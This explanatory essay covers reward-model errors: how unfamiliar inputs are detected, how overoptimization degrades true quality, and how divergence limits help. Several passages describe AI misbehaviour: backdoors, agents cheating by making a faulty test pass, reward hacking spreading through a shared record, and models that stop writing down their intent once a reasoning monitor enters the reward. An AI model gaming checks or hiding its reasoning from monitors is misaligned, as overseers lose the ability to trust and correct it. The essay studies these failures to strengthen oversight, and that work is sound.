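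*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) sets out the main rules on stopping in Microsoft's draft code. A model must fail its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code, and it must never resist interruption or shutdown. Once it reaches the agreed stopping condition for autonomous work, it may not continue or restart without new authorization. Microsoft isn't yet training models on the draft, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

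These rules govern the model that acts, not the reward model that scores it. They apply when a task conflicts with a rule or reaches an agreed limit, not when a score is unreliable. An MAI agent could therefore follow the code and still carry out a bad plan, if the plan broke no rule and its score was undeservedly high.

The reward model nevertheless affects whether a policy learns to follow such a code. Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a task. Three work around a restriction and finish, and the fourth stops at the restriction and reports that it can't continue. If the reward model gives 1 for a finished task and 0 for an unfinished one, GRPO gives each of the first three an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth −1.73. Training would then discourage the only attempt that obeyed the code. To teach the policy to stop, the reward model has to score the fourth attempt above the other three.

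## Can a value model tell that an input is unfamiliar?

Abstaining, deferring and halting all depend on detecting that an input is unfamiliar to the value model. Where nobody can write a simple check, like the one for a missing backup, designers look at the model's scores, its disagreement with other models, the input's distance from the training data, or unusual processing inside the network. Each of these signals identifies unfamiliar inputs better than chance in some tests, but a useful detector has to do much better than chance.

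### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a value model scores a million inputs, and 1% of them are unfamiliar. A detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones.

| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |

Only 16% of the flags are correct, because familiar inputs are far more numerous and produce many false alarms. If an administrator spent five minutes on each flag, checking them all would take about 4,900 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The 500 unfamiliar inputs that were not flagged get scores that look like any others.

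This problem doesn't show up in a test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, where 95% of the flags would be right. When only 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the false alarm rate has to fall below 1% before half the flags are right. If 10% were unfamiliar, 68% of the original detector's flags would be right. So the detector is more useful in a training run whose policy has drifted than for an agent that mostly does routine jobs.

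Researchers often summarize a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The detector in the example would have an AUROC of about 0.99 if its scores for the two kinds of input followed bell curves of equal width.

### Looking for doubt in the scores

The easiest signal to compute is the reward model's confidence in a comparison, which depends only on the difference between two scores. This confidence is a poor guide to unfamiliarity because it is low for two familiar responses that are equally good and can be high for unfamiliar ones. For example, the reward model scores the plan to delete the orders table at 3.1 and the indexing plan at 1.2, so it prefers the deletion plan with 87% confidence.

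The energy score uses the level of the scores as well as the difference:

energy = −ln(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

The energy score comes from classification, where a network produces a number for each class that tends to rise as the input looks more like that class's training examples. High numbers mean low energy, which suggests a familiar input. LeVine and colleagues adapted the score to reward models in 2023 as a simple baseline, partly because it requires only the model's outputs. They used it to detect the translated source texts and summaries on which their reward model had lost accuracy.

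| Text translated | Gap between confidence and accuracy | AUROC | Translated inputs that pass as familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | – | – |
| Source texts (prompts) | 10.8% | 0.63 | 71.5% |
| Summaries (responses) | 20.0% | 0.73 | 71.5% |
| Both | 19.8% | 0.77 | 60.2% |

By the field's usual convention, the last column applies when the detector is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs and so wrongly flags the other 5%. Even in the easiest case, such a detector would catch only about 4,000 of the 10,000 unfamiliar inputs in the example above, and 7% of the inputs it flagged would be unfamiliar.

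Encouragingly, the table shows that translating the summaries harmed the reward model more than translating the source texts did, and was also easier to detect. The results for garbled English texts are less encouraging, because the reward model was most overconfident when the researchers had garbled only a few words, and detection was harder with fewer garbled words.

Energy also has a weakness in principle. Bradley-Terry training treats scores of 2.0 and 0.5 as equally good as scores of 102.0 and 100.5, but the first pair has an energy of −2.2 and the second has an energy of −102.2. Classifier scores can be shifted in a similar way, and the energy score often works on them anyway, so this doesn't make it useless. But training doesn't make the level of a reward model's scores track familiarity, so a designer would have to test the signal again on each new model.

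### Disagreement between reward models

Disagreement among an ensemble of value models can signal that an input is unfamiliar, without relying on any one model's confidence. When the training comparisons don't determine how an input should be scored, the models may score it differently.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 25 reward models for each task and model size. They made these by pretraining five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuning each one five times. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons like the training data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's answers. Agreement among the models fell further as a policy was trained against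 one of them.

Reward models therefore disagree more as inputs move away from the training data. Disagreement grows much less among reward models built from the same pretrained model, because they tend to overrate the same responses. In one test, summaries chosen with a single reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. That rose to 87.3% with five reward models that shared their pretraining and 90% with five that were pretrained separately. Many developers will find separate pretraining too expensive, because it requires pretraining a language model five times.

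Ensemble members that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against such an ensemble, the share of its answers containing a list rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human comparisons. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. All the members rewarded these habits, so there was little disagreement to detect.

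A little algebra shows why. Write the score from member i as

scoreᵢ = true reward + b + eᵢ

where b is an error that all the members share and eᵢ is that member's own error. The spread of the scores depends only on the eᵢ. If ten models all overrate the deletion plan by 3 and their own errors are around 0.3, the spread is about 0.3 and the plan looks well understood. Adding members makes the average more precise but leaves b untouched. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a corresponding result for training. If the members' errors have no common bias, a policy trained on a large enough ensemble does as well as one trained on the true reward, but a shared bias survives however many members there are.

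Earlier research found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near their decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues think this explains their result, because training a policy can push its responses far from the reward models' training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### A constant that looks like doubt

Ensembles can also give false alarms because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between a model's scores for a prompt. Each model can add its own constant to all those scores without changing its predictions, so the models' scores can differ even when their predictions match.

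| | Deletion plan | Indexing plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Model 2 | 13.1 | 11.2 | 1.9 |
| Model 3 | 3.1 | 5.0 | −1.9 |

Models 1 and 2 agree completely on how the two plans compare, but their scores for the deletion plan are ten points apart. A pessimistic rule that penalized this spread would lower the plan's score for no good reason. Models 1 and 3 give the deletion plan the same score but rank the two plans differently, so a detector that used only that score would miss their disagreement.

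Eisenstein and colleagues fix the level of the scores by adding a small penalty, proportional to (r_A + r_B)², for each training pair. This pulls the midpoint of the two scores toward zero in every model. But the penalty applies only to training pairs, so the models' constants could drift apart again on unfamiliar prompts. That drift might help detect such prompts, but it would be a poor guide to whether the models disagree about which plan to choose. Another option is to measure disagreement about the difference between two responses' scores, where the constants cancel. Xu and colleagues' preference model avoids the problem in a similar way.

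### Confident and wrong

The most careful comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models is *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich. It gives each response a range instead of a single score:

score ± β × uncertainty

where β sets the width. A verdict on two responses counts as confident if their ranges don't overlap. Every verdict then belongs to one of four groups: confident and right, unsure and right, unsure and wrong, or confident and wrong.

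With β = 2 and an uncertainty of 1.5, the deletion plan's range runs from 0.1 to 6.1. The indexing plan, with an uncertainty of 0.2, has a range of 0.8 to 1.6. The ranges overlap, so the system can ask someone. If the model put the deletion plan's uncertainty at only 0.5, that plan's range would be 2.1 to 4.1. The ranges would no longer overlap, so the model would confidently and wrongly rank deletion above indexing, and nothing would trigger the system to abstain or defer.

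The study compares four methods:

- An ensemble of 20 small networks, all reading the features of one fixed language model.
- An ensemble of eight adapters, which are small sets of added weights that adjust the language model's own layers.
- A single model that runs 20 times with different features randomly switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout.
- A Bayesian linear head, whose uncertainty, like that of Xu and colleagues' preference model, grows when a response's features point in directions that the training comparisons barely covered.

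The researchers trained these on three preference datasets, with between about 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench. The language models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, though the adapters and dropout went only up to 4 billion because of their cost. To rank the methods, the study uses a formula that rewards confident right verdicts and penalizes confident wrong ones:

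ranking score = CR / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CW / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

Here w is the model's accuracy, CR is the share of all verdicts that are confident and right, and CW is the share that are confident and wrong. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time. One is confident about every pair and scores 0.40. The other is confident on only 55% of the pairs (right on 50% of all pairs and wrong on 5%) and scores 0.46, so being selective raises the score.

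The Bayesian head did best in most settings but trailed the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both of these methods did much better when they started from a language model that had already learned to predict preferences than from a general one. With a general starting model, the adapters and dropout did better because they adjust the language model itself. Most earlier work started from general models and, according to *RewardUQ*, could have got better results with a different starting model.

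The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which the study attributes to greater overconfidence. The share of confident right verdicts rose faster with model size than the share of confident wrong ones fell. But in the calibration results, small models also tended to be slightly overconfident when their predictions weren't near 50%, though most were. The evidence suggests that a company can't expect a bigger reward model to be proportionately better at detecting its own errors.

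The researchers deliberately ran all of these tests outside reinforcement learning, so that the details of a training run wouldn't obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. That is a sensible way to compare methods, but a method that makes few confident errors on RewardBench's ready-made pairs could make many more by the end of a training run.

### Distance from the training data

A detector can measure how far an input lies from the training examples instead of using the scores. It usually computes this distance between the network's internal features. Yu and colleagues' feature predictor and Xu and colleagues' uncertainty score are both detectors of this kind, and so, in effect, is the Bayesian head.

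A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

where z is the input's list of features, m is the average list in the training data, and S records how the features vary and move together. Suppose one feature typically varies by 10 and another by 1, independently. An input that is 10 away from the average on the first feature has a distance of 1, which is unremarkable. An input that is 10 away on the second has a distance of 10.

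Unlike an ensemble, this method can show that an input is far from the data even when several models would agree on a wrong score. But the distance can reflect only differences that the network represents strongly, and the difference between a test server and the live server may not be among them. An attacker who can adjust an input may also be able to give it ordinary-looking features.

### Checking how the network reached the score

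Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, looks for unusual processing instead of unusual inputs. A reward model might give a plan the same high score either because the plan protects the company's data or because a phrase in it triggers a quirk of the network. The method aims to flag the second case without requiring anyone to understand how the whole network works.

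Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on two language models. They had trained each model to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The main detectors learned only from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names.

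The table shows AUROC for four of the ten sets of questions, first as an average over detectors and then for the best one.

| Questions | Mistral 7B: average | Mistral 7B: best | Llama 3.1 8B: average | Llama 3.1 8B: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

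Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic and close to chance on several other subjects. Llama, the more capable model, was harder to monitor outside arithmetic. On some subjects it had never properly learned the faulty rule, so a detector would have had nothing to find, but it had learned the rules for populations and sentiment. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, an earlier report from the same project, attributes the difference to Llama's internal states, which differed less clearly between Alice and Bob prompts. Two models are too few to show that greater capability caused the difference.

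Trying a different detector rarely helped. Results for the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those for two other detectors that use the network's internal states, so all three succeeded and failed on almost the same tasks. According to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, more ambitious methods that traced which parts of the network had influenced the answer did not consistently beat detectors that use only the internal states.

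EleutherAI's *MAD research update* described the first version of this experiment and reported an average AUROC of 0.95. That version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could do well by noticing that a prompt didn't contain "Alice". When the researchers added more names, detection became much worse on many of the tasks. The company could be misled in the same way if it tested its detector only on database plans from one template.

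A newer method, presented in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), gets much better results on a different task. It uses a small set of trusted examples on which the network is known to behave normally. The method makes many small random changes to the network's weights and records how each change affects the network's error on every trusted example. It does the same for the new input, using the network's own answer as the target because the right answer is unknown. If the network's error on the new input rises and falls with its errors on the trusted examples, the network is probably using the same internal mechanism for both. A low correlation suggests that a different mechanism produced the answer.

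They tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a network and activates with a trigger. A backdoor must leave ordinary answers unchanged, so it tends to rely on weights that aren't needed for them, and the random changes expose this. On language models, the AUROC was above 0.98 for each type of backdoor, even when an attacker had disguised the network's internal states. The evidence for unfamiliar inputs is preliminary and comes from image models.

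Even a perfect version might not flag the plan to delete the orders table. A backdoor uses a separate mechanism, but the reward model may score the plan with the same mechanism it uses for chat answers, rewarding clear structure and a polite tone. The score would then be wrong even though the processing was normal.

### What no detector can learn

Some of these failures may reflect a mathematical limit. A detector normally learns only from familiar examples, because nobody can collect samples of everything the value model might meet. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when such a detector can approach the best possible error rate, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

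In general, a value model can't tell that an input is unfamiliar. One obstacle is that the same input could come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar source, and the best way to treat it then depends on facts that the training data don't contain. Fang and colleagues prove that the problem can remain even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite training set has gaps, and the data could look the same whether a gap is a familiar region that the sample missed or a region where the unfamiliar inputs lie. Fang and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere, but they also identify conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when there are finitely many possible inputs and no overlap. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extended the theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* to the measures that researchers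 commonly report, and again found that detection is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved one of the earlier conjectures. They showed that detection isn't always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, even if the number of training examples isn't limited in advance. Detection becomes learnable if there is a known minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The detector accepts any input within that gap's width of a training example and flags the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because none can be that close to a familiar one, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region. Certain assumptions about how smoothly the inputs are distributed also make detection possible.

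These results help explain why detectors do well at telling photographs of one kind of object from very different images. They are less encouraging for language. If familiar inputs were spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides ten times the width of the gap, a detector would need billions of examples to cover most of it. Real text is far less evenly spread, so the number needed in practice could be much smaller. But the database case may have no gap at all, since changing one word can turn a harmless plan into a disastrous one.

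### Familiar and wrong

A detector that found every unfamiliar input would still miss many wrong scores, because a value model can also be wrong on familiar inputs. It would also flag some correct scores. LeVine and colleagues' reward model gave mostly correct verdicts on French, Spanish and German summaries, even though they were unfamiliar. The missed errors are more dangerous. If annotators tended to prefer longer answers, a reward model will learn that preference from its best-covered data. Its ensemble members will agree, the features will look ordinary, and the model will compute the score as usual, so none of the signals will give a warning.

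Eisenstein and colleagues found biases of this kind in their summarization data, where people slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied more from the source. Training against the ensemble roughly doubled both the length and the amount of copying. The resulting summaries looked very different from those in the human comparisons, but the bias was already in that data.

The assistant's lists are even harder to catch one at a time. About 8% of the responses in the human comparisons contained a list, so a single answer with a list is familiar, but the proportion of lists changed. At the original rate, a random batch of 100 answers would contain about eight lists, give or take three, and a batch with 50 would be unmistakable. EleutherAI also found that detectors worked better on whole batches than on single inputs. A batch test suits a training run, which developers can pause while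 they investigate, but it doesn't help the company when one plan arrives and the agent is waiting for an answer.

The developers also can't learn from the batch test whether the lists are bad, since users may like them. To find out, someone has to judge a sample of the answers afresh, including answers that no detector flagged.

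## What optimization does to an undetected scoring error

An undetected scoring error may do little harm if it affects only one decision. It does much more harm in training, because training makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they are good or merely overrated.

Average accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is a poor measure of this harm. Suppose a reward model gives the right score, 0, to 999 of every 1,000 responses that a policy writes, and gives the last one an undeserved 10. Fully optimizing the policy against this score, with a KL penalty of strength τ, multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/τ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With τ = 1, the overrated response's weight grows from 0.001 to 0.001 × e^10, or about 22, while the others keep a combined weight of 0.999. After rescaling, the policy gives the overrated response 96% of the time.

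If the response gets −10 instead, the policy stops giving it and loses one ordinary response in 1,000. The two errors are equally large and count equally in an average, but training makes the response more common only when it is overrated. LeVine and colleagues chose the fully translated examples on which they found 64.4% accuracy. A policy in training would have moved toward whichever inputs the reward model overrated, where the model's accuracy could be much lower.

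*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap between accuracy and results. It studied three methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, so that the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward model. For two of the methods, accuracy at picking the preferred response had little or no relation to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's summaries. The third showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

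### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labeled by the gold model. They then optimized against each proxy, using best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

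The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives its peak.

| Method | Gain in gold score | Peaks at d = | Gain is gone at d = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | d(α − βd) | α / 2β | α / β |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | e^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

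The constants α and β differ between methods and proxies. Broadly, α describes the early gain and β describes how sharply the curve bends downward. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-N peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). That corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. At d = 5, the chosen responses are no better than those from the starting policy.

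The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula also fits well, except very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes and sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Individual questions don't follow the curve neatly, and on this one the gold score recovered at much larger N.

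Random error alone wouldn't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the true reward plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves with equal spread, the true reward would rise half as much as the proxy score and would never drop. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which features such as length no longer indicate quality. This is a good argument for loud failure, since a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could warn developers before most of the decline. The detector wouldn't recover the gain lost to noise, which also affects familiar responses.

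Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies without one, and these also improved and then got worse as the divergence grew. Those with a loose limit on divergence often performed best after only a quarter of the training data.

### How much optimization the comparisons can support

A company that can't detect every error could still limit how hard it optimizes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how that limit should depend on the amount of training data. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows in proportion to

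√min(log M, K)

where K is the divergence budget, meaning the KL divergence the policy may use, and M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model.

The theory treats the responses' true rewards as independent draws from a bell curve with spread σ. A policy that moves K nats from a starting policy with no information about the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K) on average. The amount of data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the theory assumes that they provide no information about any others. If a fraction p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the data can help the policy find the best of about 2pM candidates, so the gain is limited to the smaller of σ√(2K) and σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

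More optimization is therefore useful only until K reaches about log(pM). Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises that point by log 10, or about 2.3 nats. With p = 0.01, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling on the gain by only 12%. The 2.3 nats may be optimistic because it comes from the upper bound. Aouad and colleagues construct a procedure to show that such gains are achievable, and it supports an increase half as large.

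They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, a language model wrote 600 responses, which they paired to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 responses to 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any N.

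For the smallest proxies, trained on clean labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to √log M to clearly choose between them, but √log M fit better for the larger proxies when the labels were clean. Across all settings, the new formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation, even though true rewards in the experiment didn't quite follow bell curves.

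The slow growth with data is well supported, but the exact formula is less so. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing responses, so nobody yet knows whether the law holds when a policy learns to write new ones. A real reward model can also generalize to responses that nobody compared, which the theory rules out.

The theory still gives a rough idea of how much unfamiliarity lowers the limit on optimization. Suppose a set contains 300,000 chat comparisons, and one in 100 of its responses is relevant to a typical chat question but only one in 100,000 to the orders table. The limit is then about 8.7 nats for the chat question and 1.9 for the table. In best-of-N terms, the company could use its reward model to choose among about 16,000 chat answers, but only about 18 database plans. A limit suited to the chat questions would be far too loose for the plans, and the company couldn't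 tell this from the scores.

### A divergence limit as a stopping rule

Developers can turn such a limit into a form of halting by choosing a maximum KL divergence before training and stopping when the policy reaches it. This doesn't require a detector, so it works even when every unfamiliar response gets an ordinary-looking score.

Stopping too early usually costs less than stopping too late. The formulas by Gao and colleagues give the share of the best possible gain that remains at different distances:

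| Stopping point | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Half the best d | 75% | 85% |
| The best d | 100% | 100% |
| Twice the best d | 0% | 61% |
| Three times the best d | less than −100% | −30% |

Halving d from its best value cuts the KL divergence to a quarter of its best value. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore aim well short of it, at least if the true curve looks like these.

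A divergence limit is cautious, but it gives no warning when the reward model fails. It stops every run at the same distance from the starting policy whether or not the reward model has failed, and it doesn't show which responses were overrated. Developers have to judge fresh samples during training to find where true quality peaks, because the proxy score keeps rising past that point. Gao and colleagues could see quality fall only because they had a gold model to measure it.

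A limit on KL divergence that suits one optimization method may be wrong for another. In the experiments in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. The paper also warns that a small, well-aimed change to a policy can substantially alter its behavior while using little KL divergence. The usual KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It made the gold score level off sooner but didn't produce a better policy at any given divergence, though the researchers suspect this result depends on their training settings.

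A single limit for all prompts is probably too crude as well. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) studied 500 prompts and found that the distribution of proxy scores near the top of their range differed widely between prompts. Choosing the top-scoring response worked well at first, but on many combinations of tasks and models its true reward fell as the number of responses grew toward 1,024. A consistently cautious rule avoided this fall but stopped improving early. A rule that set its caution separately for each prompt generally did better than either, but it becomes unreliable with fewer than about 50 responses, which is more than most agents will write for one database plan.

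Developers can also move the peak by collecting new verdicts during training. If they divide a run into k rounds and retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons before each one, Gao and colleagues calculate that the gain becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k)

With four rounds, the gain at the old peak would be about 2.4 times as large. They derived this from their formula without testing it, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. But it suggests why new comparisons could be worth more than the 2.3-nat figure implies. Aouad and colleagues assume that someone chooses the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about the rewards, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. Comparing the policy's current outputs adds data where its search has found high scores, which favors deferring over halting.

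### Errors too rare for the limit to catch

A divergence limit can fail completely if a few errors are large enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how quickly larger errors become rarer. The error is light-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, such as e^(−x), and heavy-tailed if that chance shrinks more slowly than every exponential.

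Suppose the starting policy gives a certain response with probability one in a billion, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000. Training raises its probability to 1% and leaves the rest of the policy's behavior in the same proportions. The KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.15 nats

This divergence is less than the about 0.19 nats that come from choosing the better of two responses, so almost any limit would allow it. But the error adds 0.01 × 10,000, or 100, to the average proxy reward. The true reward barely changes, because the policy behaves as before 99% of the time.

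If errors were light-tailed, with a chance of e^(−x) of exceeding x, an error of 10,000 would be so rare that raising its probability to 1% would take a KL divergence of about 100 nats. With heavy tails, the policy can keep finding larger errors that require less divergence. An error of a million with a starting probability of one in a trillion would also add 100 to the proxy reward if training raised its probability to 0.01%, which would take less than 0.002 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy can end up no better than the starting one. Ordinary training may not find such a policy, however.

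Reward models don't seem to have had this problem, at least in 2024. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on random text and on text from a language model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for high-scoring inputs with an optimization method designed for attacks. Producing the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find inputs that raise it more, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

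Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome either. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without bound. Real policies overoptimize, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. In their example, the reward model is unbiased at every level of quality but makes errors only on middling responses. Middling responses with large errors in their favor can outscore excellent ones, so they receive the highest scores. Selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings the average quality back to where it started.

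Replacing KL divergence with the stricter Rényi divergence can help against enormous errors, because Rényi divergence puts more weight on responses whose probability has grown by a large factor. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the sum, over all responses, of (new probability)² / (old probability). Raising the one-in-a-billion response to 1% gives a divergence of 11.5 nats by this measure, compared with 0.15 for KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence keeps reward inflation finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In the paper's experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on the reward model, Rényi divergence also kept the proxy and gold scores closer together than KL divergence did.

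A simpler protection is an alarm for extreme scores. A chat reward model that usually gives scores between −5 and 5 should never give 10,000, so the most dangerous error in the theory is also the easiest to notice. The deletion plan's score of 3.1 is harder to notice because it is within the normal range. Clipping all scores to that range would also prevent enormous errors, but Kwa and colleagues point out that this distorts the goal when real outcomes are extreme. If the company clipped every loss at −10, permanently destroying the orders would score no worse than an afternoon of website problems. An alarm can flag extreme scores while preserving the information that some losses are enormous.

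### What a policy learns from a rewarded error

So far, the harm from an error has been a worse response to the prompt that triggered it. The harm is greater if a policy that earns rewards for exploiting errors also behaves worse elsewhere. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking by current models is a systemic risk and no longer just a collection of isolated bugs.

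In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking in coding tasks. It scored 0% on the main test of misaligned behavior, the same as a version trained without the hacks. But a feature inside the network that the researchers associate with a toxic persona was noticeably more active on the test prompts. They call this suggestive evidence of an early warning. This favors loud failure, since a monitor of the network's internals might raise an alarm while the policy's answers still look normal.

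Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) studied reward hacking that a model learned in the kind of training Anthropic uses. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites it among several works showing that reward hacking learned on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones. If so, an undetected scoring error may cause harm on tasks that the value model scores correctly and that are unrelated to the inputs a detector would need to flag.

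Vaid's own experiments used released models as agents, with no further training. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. The automatic check that marked submissions "accepted" had the same role as a value model that overrates a bad response, though it wasn't a learned model.

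When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they shared a record of their teammates' submissions, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. On a second problem, with the record empty again, 70% of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. This difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, which suggests that the effect came mainly from the contents of the conversation.

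Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show more clearly how cheating spreads than how often it would start in ordinary use.

Rejecting cheats doesn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents who then saw it cheated. In another, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label works as permission, and that agents can learn a method that passes from the code itself, even when it is labeled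 "rejected".

Warnings worked much better before a teammate's cheat was marked as accepted than afterward. When an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted in the record. In networks of 256 agents without acceptance labels, the share of cheaters reached 30% without warnings and 12% when the honest agents posted them.

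These results strongly favor catching an error before the system rewards it. They also give a reason to be careful about who receives the alert. If the company's system posts every rejected database plan to a log that its other agents read, those agents may learn how to write another such plan. Sending the alert to the administrator and removing the plan from the shared log should avoid this, though Vaid leaves the effect of removal for future research.

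An alarm can also stop working if developers make it part of the reward. Vaid describes earlier research by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor detected reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward and optimized hard against it, the agents kept hacking but stopped writing down their intent. The monitor was now part of the value model, so the cases it missed became scoring errors that the policy could find. To keep an alarm reliable, developers therefore have to leave at least one detector out of the reward and use it only to decide when to stop or ask a person.

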